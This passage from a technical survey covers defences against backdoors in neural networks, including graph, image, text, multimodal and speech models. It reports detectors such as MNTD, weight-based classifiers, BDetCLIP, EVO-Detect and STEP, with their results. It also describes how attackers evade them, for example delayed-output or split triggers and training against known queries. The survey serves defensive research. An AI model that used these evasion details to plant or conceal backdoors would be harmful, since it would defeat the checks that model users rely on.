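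Most of the defences above clean a training graph, which doesn't help someone who has only a finished model. A buyer with clean data can try to repair the model without first detecting a backdoor. On a collection of protein graphs, Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that retraining with clean data equal to 5% of the dataset left an ASR of 42% to 86%, depending on the architecture. With 20%, the ASR was still 23% to 63%. Their method, GraphNAD, retrains a copy of the model and then makes the original match the copy's internal patterns. It reduced the ASR to below 5% with 3% clean data.

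### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that a small enough trigger cannot change a prediction, whatever the trigger looks like. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) provides such a proof for whole-graph classification by dividing each graph into pieces, classifying them separately and taking a vote.

Suppose 100 pieces vote 70 to 30 for "harmless", and each altered node or edge can change at most one vote. After 19 alterations the result is at worst 51 to 49, so the label stays the same, but a twentieth could produce a tie. A trigger of three fully connected nodes, attached by one edge, counts as seven alterations (three nodes and four edges) and could not change the label.

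The guarantee holds with certainty, even if the classifier has a backdoor. An earlier certified defence, in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, relied on random sampling and was ineffective in some cases. *AGNNCert* (2025) also gives a guarantee without randomness, and it covers arbitrary changes to nodes, edges and features. None of these defences shows whether a model contains a backdoor, and the guarantee is very weak when the vote is close.

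### Shared datasets but no common benchmark

Graph research has no widely used equivalent of BackdoorBench. The closest is Bkd-FedGNN, which covers only federated learning. *FedLSG* (2026), a defence for that setting, still cites Bkd-FedGNN.

Researchers who work on node classification do share many ingredients. The papers on RIGBD, SimGuard, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN all use Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and all test GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. They also split the data in the same way, with 80% for training and half of the rest carrying triggers. Even so, their results for the same defence can be completely different. This is how RIGBD did against UGBA on PubMed in each paper:

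| Tested by | Attacked nodes in training | ASR without defence | ASR with RIGBD | Clean accuracy with RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 160 | 96.4% | 0.01% | 85.1% |
| Pan and Chen | 160 | 99.5% | 11.8% | 84.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 40 | 91.8% | 95.5% | 78.1% |
| Liu, Huang and colleagues | as in the original attack paper | 93.5% | 97.0% | 76.7% |

The number of attacked nodes may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Three of the papers used 160 attacked nodes on Flickr, yet DPGBA's ASR after RIGBD was 0% in one, 10% in another and 86% in the third. RIGBD's fourth step is a more likely cause, because it infers the target class from a single node. If a clean node has the highest score, RIGBD retrains the model against the wrong class, which would leave the backdoor in place and damage accuracy, as in the last two rows. Liu, Huang and colleagues also report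 that RIGBD found none of the triggers in their test.

Papers define Prune differently. The original version removed the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity, but *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024) used a cut-off of 20%, and *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.2. Some researchers apply Prune only to the training graph, while others also apply it to new graphs. *DMGNN* (2024), another defence, was tested on the same three attacks but with a different type of graph neural network.

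The attack success rate (ASR) may be unreliable because testers usually attach triggers to half of the test nodes at once, and a trigger on one node can affect its neighbours. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) reports that earlier studies measured the ASR inaccurately and that testers need to isolate each trigger's effect. Testing one triggered node at a time would do this but require a separate run for every node.

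## Detectors meant to work in several domains

Neural Cleanse fits a patch of pixels, BAIT follows the words of a sentence and RIGBD cuts edges in a graph, so none of them can run in another's domain without major changes. Most published defences are equally narrow. Abad and colleagues counted 140 tested in a single domain and only 20 tested in several. Of those 20, 70% work on a model's weights, compared with 44% of the single-domain defences. About 18% of the defences that work on weights had been tested in several domains, compared with 6% of those that work on inputs. This pattern is plausible because weights are numbers in every domain, whereas a patch of pixels has no direct equivalent in a sentence.

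A defence tested in several domains does not necessarily work in all of them. Fine-pruning, which acts on the weights, ruined the text models in BackdoorMBTI. Reese and colleagues report that even in TrojAI, where teams worked on models from several domains, including simulated agents and cybersecurity, every change of domain took significant work.

### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers who say that a detector transfers may mean any of three things:

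- Rebuilding: they keep the idea but write a new method for the new domain. PICCOLO, for example, searches for triggers as Neural Cleanse does, but with mixtures of words instead of pixels.
- Refitting: they keep the code but give it new settings, clean samples or example models, and train the detector again.
- Reuse: they run the trained detector on new models without changing anything.

A company that buys sign classifiers, chatbots and voice assistants would like a detector it can reuse for all of them. Otherwise it has to pay for new data and computation to refit the detector in each domain, or hire researchers to rebuild it.

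### MNTD: judging a model by its answers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, designed MNTD, a meta-classifier that usually needs only black-box access, provided the model gives a probability for each class. It works as follows:

1. Train 2,048 clean models for the same task as the suspect model. They can be much less accurate than the suspect, so a small clean dataset is enough.
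2. Train another 2,048 models, each with a backdoor that has a random trigger, target and poisoning rate.
3. Give every model the same ten inputs, or queries, and record its answers. For a ten-class task, this describes each model with 100 numbers.
4. Train a small neural network to separate clean from backdoored models using these numbers. At the same time, adjust the ten queries so that the two groups answer them more differently.
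5. Give the suspect model the ten tuned queries and let the network judge its answers.

The tuning matters because a backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs. Without tuning, the ROC-AUC fell by as much as 30%.

The same formula produces the random triggers for pictures, sound and tables:

x′ = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)t + αx)

Here t is a random pattern, m marks the part of the input x that it covers, and α sets how transparent the pattern is. For example, m might mark a small square in a picture, a fraction of a second in a speech recording, or a few hours in a household's electricity record. For text, the program inserts one or two random words instead.

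Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each type of attack. The table gives the ROC-AUC. A local trigger covers part of the input, and a blended one covers all of it.

| Task | MNTD, local trigger | MNTD, blended trigger | Neural Cleanse, local trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.537 |
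| Spoken commands | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.912 |
| Electricity records | 0.981 | 1.000 | cannot run |
| Film reviews | 0.892 | not tested | cannot run |

Neural Cleanse cannot run on the last two tasks because they have only two classes. It did run on speech, probably because every clip lasted one second, so the inputs had a fixed size.

These results show that the detector was successfully refitted for images, speech and electricity records. Text required some changes to the method, because a query made of words cannot be tuned in small steps. Xu and colleagues instead tuned embeddings and fed them directly into the model, which requires access to its embedding layer.

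They also reused trained detectors unchanged, but only within a task. A detector trained on small square triggers had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.89 on larger shapes such as hearts and watermarks. When they trained the example models on other data, the results for digits hardly changed, but the ROC-AUC for local triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.920 to 0.834. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, they trained the detector on five network architectures and applied it to a sixth. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on which architecture they left out.

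An MNTD detector trained on image models cannot be used on speech models, because its ten queries are images. Reuse within a task is also less reliable than these figures suggest, since Qiu and colleagues later found that just training the clean models for longer could reduce MNTD's performance to chance.

An attacker who knows the queries and the network can always evade the basic version. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the network's weights at random for each check and tuning only the queries. Against attackers who trained their models to fool a random network of their own, this version had an average ROC-AUC of 0.89 across the five tasks, with a low of 0.756 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10. An attacker who trained against many random networks might evade it more often.

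### A linear classifier for weights

Querying a model requires inputs that suit its domain, while reading its weights does not. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers, T, and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

where p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. The detector learns w and b from clean and backdoored example models. To avoid fitting millions of weights to a few hundred models, it first finds the 25 weight tensors (blocks of weights) that best separate the two groups, then keeps the 1,000 most useful weights from those. If all the models began as copies of a public one, it can also subtract the original weights, so that only the changes remain.

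The detector can also sort the weights in each tensor, since two networks with the weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) may compute the same function. Sorting turns both into (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9), but discards the information about which connection each weight belongs to.

Sorting is worthwhile only for some models. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where networks started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign classifier. Models fine-tuned from a common original already have their units in the same order. TrojAI's question-answering models were of this kind, and sorting lowered the ROC-AUC on them from 0.97 to 0.81. A user therefore has to know something about how the suspect model was made to decide whether to sort.

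Without sorting, the linear classifier had these ROC-AUCs in TrojAI:

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising pictures | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in pictures | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Acting in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Acting in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

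The method did well on pictures, text and simulated agents, but each round supplied new example models, so it was again being refitted. The largest gap in its results was between two rounds on the same task, so a change of domain is not always the main difficulty. Another weight-based detector also failed on the later round, and Reese and colleagues suggest that the varied triggers in that round may have left inconsistent traces in the weights.

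The linear classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on small models that classify clothing, even when the training and test models had different triggers. But it has one coefficient for each selected weight, so it cannot score a network with a different architecture.

A team at the research institute SRI built a more flexible detector, which describes each layer by histograms of its weights and related eigenvalues. These can be computed for networks of any shape. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.77 on a text round, 0.67 on cybersecurity models that examine PDF files, and 0.98 on simulated agents. It rarely led the competition, partly because histograms leave out much of the information in the weights.

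Weight analysis also becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor's traces can be statistically insignificant among so many weights. More weights also give an attacker more places to hide a backdoor, and the detector may need more example models to find it. The linear classifier's results above don't cover TrojAI's later rounds on large language models, so they don't show how much its performance would fall on them.

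### Scanning without example models

The maximum-margin test in *MM-BD* avoids the example models by comparing a model's classes with one another. For each class c, it searches for an input x that maximises

score of c − highest score of any other class

using the scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. The input doesn't have to look like anything real. A backdoor tends to make the model extremely confident in the target, so that class can reach an unusually large margin.

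Suppose nine classes of a ten-class model reach margins between 30 and 45, and the tenth reaches 90. The test fits a curve to the first nine and calculates the probability that a clean model would produce a value as high as 90. If that probability is below 5%, the test raises an alarm. It doesn't rely on assumptions about the trigger's size or shape.

The calculation in *MM-BD* does not depend on images, but the published tests used image classifiers. The search requires the model's gradients and inputs that can be changed in small steps, so a version for text would have to search over embeddings or use some other substitute. No class stands out if the attack targets all of them, and a model that writes text has no short list of classes to compare. *MM-BD* is therefore promising for other classifiers, but its results do not show that it transfers between domains.

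A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego found a similar signal without any search. A backdoor that works on every class forces the target class to accept a wide range of internal representations. In many architectures, this gives the target's row in the last weight matrix an unusually large sum. If the largest row sum is 9, the next is 4 and the smallest is 2, the team's test statistic is the gap divided by the range:

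(9 − 4) / (9 − 2) = 0.71

A value near 1 means that one class stands far apart from the rest. The calculation takes almost no time and can run on classifiers in any domain if their last internal representation contains no negative numbers. However, the normal amount of variation differs between architectures and datasets, so having many example models still helps users set the threshold.

### Models that combine pictures and text

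Some models accept two kinds of data at once. CLIP, for instance, turns pictures and captions into representations that it can compare. To classify a picture, it finds the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish", is most similar. A backdoored version shifts the representations of pictures with a trigger towards that of the target class's caption.

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, used the captions to check incoming pictures. They found that a triggered picture responds less than a clean one when the meaning of a caption changes. Their detector has three steps:

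1. A language model writes several accurate descriptions of each class, and one text that combines the class name with an unrelated sentence.
2. CLIP measures how much more similar the picture is to the accurate descriptions than to the text with the unrelated sentence. The detector adds up the differences over all classes.
3. If the total is below a threshold, the detector flags the picture.

With three classes, a clean picture might have differences of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, for a total of 0.12. A triggered picture might have differences of 0.01, 0 and 0.01, for a total of 0.02.

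On ImageNet, BDetCLIP averaged a ROC-AUC between 0.946 and 0.975 for three target classes. TeCo, the best of three detectors that examine only the picture, averaged between 0.881 and 0.945. BDetCLIP was also about 200 times as fast, checking 50,000 pictures in just over three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours. The language model has to write the descriptions only once.

BDetCLIP's performance depends on how its unrelated sentences are written. When Niu and colleagues raised the limit on their length from 10 to 30 words, the ROC-AUC against one blended trigger fell from 0.887 to 0.644. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for models like CLIP, BDetCLIP had a ROC-AUC of only 0.694, while STRIP reached 0.794. Niu and colleagues left attackers who know the defence to future work.

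An attacker can also split a trigger between image and text, so that the backdoor activates only when a patch in the picture and a word in the question appear together. Searching for either half alone may find nothing, so TIJO, a TrojAI detector described by Reese and colleagues, searches for both at once. Because the model first extracts objects from the picture in a separate step, TIJO searches the features of those objects instead of the pixels. This adaptation of trigger inversion raised the ROC-AUC on such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

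### Following a model's first few words

Newer image-text models write answers instead of choosing a class. Companies often fine-tune them on data from customers, who may include poisoned examples. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, designed EVO-Detect to find those examples by watching how the fine-tuned model begins its answer:

1. For each of the first five tokens, record the model's attention, which is how strongly it draws on each part of the picture and the text.
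2. Predict the same tokens again without the picture, and then without the text. Measure how far each change moves the model's probabilities.
3. Compare all these measurements with those of 64 clean examples, and allow for the variation found in harmless but unusual ones.
4. Combine them into one score, remove the examples above a threshold, and fine-tune the model again on the rest.

Suppose a sticker in the picture determines the model's answer. Removing the text might change the probabilities by only 0.05, while removing the picture, and the sticker with it, might change them by 0.60. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a gap of −0.55, which suggests that the model is ignoring the question. For a trigger in the text, the gap tends to be positive.

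Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on two models and four datasets. These are the average attack success rates after each defence, as percentages:

| Defence | Trigger in the picture | Trigger in the text | Split trigger | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 44.4 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

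BYE and TCAP also examine attention, but not how it develops over several tokens. Tracking this development seems to matter a great deal, since the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 85% for every type of trigger when EVO-Detect used only the first token. Ordinary performance averaged 74.4% with EVO-Detect and 74.9% without a defence.

An attacker can delay the backdoor's output until the model has written a few normal words. With a split trigger and a delay of seven tokens, the attack success rate after filtering rose to 43.3%. Watching 12 tokens instead of five reduced it to 3.3%, but an attacker could use a longer delay. The check already takes about four seconds per example, so processing 100,000 examples one at a time would take more than four and a half days.

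Huang and colleagues describe the method as independent of the kind of trigger, which is true of its general design. But the harmless comparison examples differ between image and text checks, and the check for split triggers can include an extra measurement. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is might have to run several versions, each with its own chance of false alarms.

### STEP: one detector for several speech tasks

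STRIP relies on triggers surviving when the defender mixes an input with other data. But some audio triggers, such as one that imitates the echo of a particular room, stop working after a slight change. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks for both kinds of unusual behaviour.

The detector mixes each recording with other speech 15 times, at three volumes, and counts how often the model's answer changes. The label of a clean recording usually changes, while a robust trigger keeps producing the target label. The detector also applies 11 milder changes, such as added noise, a different echo or a slightly different speed. These should not change the model's answer for a clean recording, but they can disable a fragile trigger. Two small anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score the two patterns of label changes.

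STEP then gives more weight to the score that varies less on clean recordings:

weight of mixing score = (1/σ_m²) / (1/σ_m² + 1/σ_c²)

where σ_m² and σ_c² are the variances of the mixing score and the mild-change score. If they are 0.01 and 0.04, the mixing score gets a weight of 0.8. The whole procedure takes 27 queries per recording and needs only the model's final label, not its probabilities.

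In speaker recognition, STEP had an average ROC-AUC of 0.979 against seven attacks, and never less than 0.949. STRIP averaged 0.904, with an almost perfect score against a simple tone trigger but only 0.76 against a room echo trigger. At the threshold where STEP's misses and false alarms were equally common, both averaged about 4.5%. A voice assistant that receives 1,000 clean commands a day would therefore raise about 45 false alarms. The tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, which probably produces stronger backdoors than a cautious attacker would choose.

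Wang and colleagues then changed the model and the task but kept all of STEP's settings, retraining only the anomaly detectors on clean recordings:

| Task | Model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | Original | 0.979 |
| Speaker recognition | Different architecture | 0.983 |
| Spoken commands | Original architecture | 0.975 |
| Spoken commands | Two different architectures | 0.926 and 0.915 |
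| Confirming a speaker's identity | Another architecture, one attack | 0.998 |

Refitting here takes unusually little effort because it needs neither backdoored models nor new settings. The transfer is still between speech tasks, not between domains. A version for images would need a new set of changes that preserve an image's meaning.

The comparison with SCALE-UP, an image detector, shows how a small technical detail can prevent transfer. SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. The equivalent for sound is to raise the volume. But the speech models in the main test first adjusted every recording to a standard level, which cancelled the change, and SCALE-UP's ROC-AUC was 0.50. On the speaker-identity system, which made no such adjustment, it was above 0.98.

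### What generality costs

Abad and colleagues argue that defences made for a particular application are often more reliable in industry, although they give no figures. Results from TrojAI offer some support. The linear classifier beat the more flexible histogram detector in all three rounds with results for both, by 0.96 to 0.88, 0.99 to 0.68 and 1.00 to 0.98. BDetCLIP and STEP also beat most of the image detectors that their designers adapted for comparison.

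But those designers had more reason to tune their own method than to tune competing ones. After Wang and colleagues tried a model without volume adjustment, SCALE-UP's failure on speech no longer looked like a basic difference between sound and pictures. A fair test would put as much effort into refitting the general detector as into building the specialised one. Specialised detectors probably have an advantage, but its size will remain uncertain until someone runs such a test.

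Using both kinds of detector may save computing time. Abad and colleagues recommend combining general and domain-specific methods, and Reese and colleagues suggest a quick weight-based scan followed by trigger inversion. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, the scan flagged 509. If trigger inversion takes two hours per model, as CEPA did on CIFAR-10, checking only those would take about 1,000 hours instead of 20,000. Trigger inversion could rule out many false alarms, but it would not be run on the backdoored model that the scan missed.

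The quick scan requires someone to train the example models first. For handwritten digits, MNTD's 4,096 models took about 12 seconds each to train, or 14 hours in total. If fine-tuning one language model took ten hours on a single processor, fine-tuning the same number would take 4.7 years. Training them from scratch would take far longer. Abad and colleagues found that defences commonly require additional models, and they name removing this requirement as an open challenge.

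Detectors can sometimes be trained on fewer models. MNTD gave good results on small image classifiers with 256 training models, and the linear classifier exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on clothing pictures with only 20. Training only on clean models is riskier. A version of MNTD trained this way was almost perfect on electricity records with blended triggers, but it scored 0.62 on digits with local triggers and did no better than guessing on film reviews.

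Defenders can also make the comparison models from the suspect model itself. Reese and colleagues report that one of the most successful methods for scanning with little data was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect, then test for unusual differences between them and the original. This avoids collecting thousands of clean and backdoored examples, but the defender still has to train new students for every model they check.
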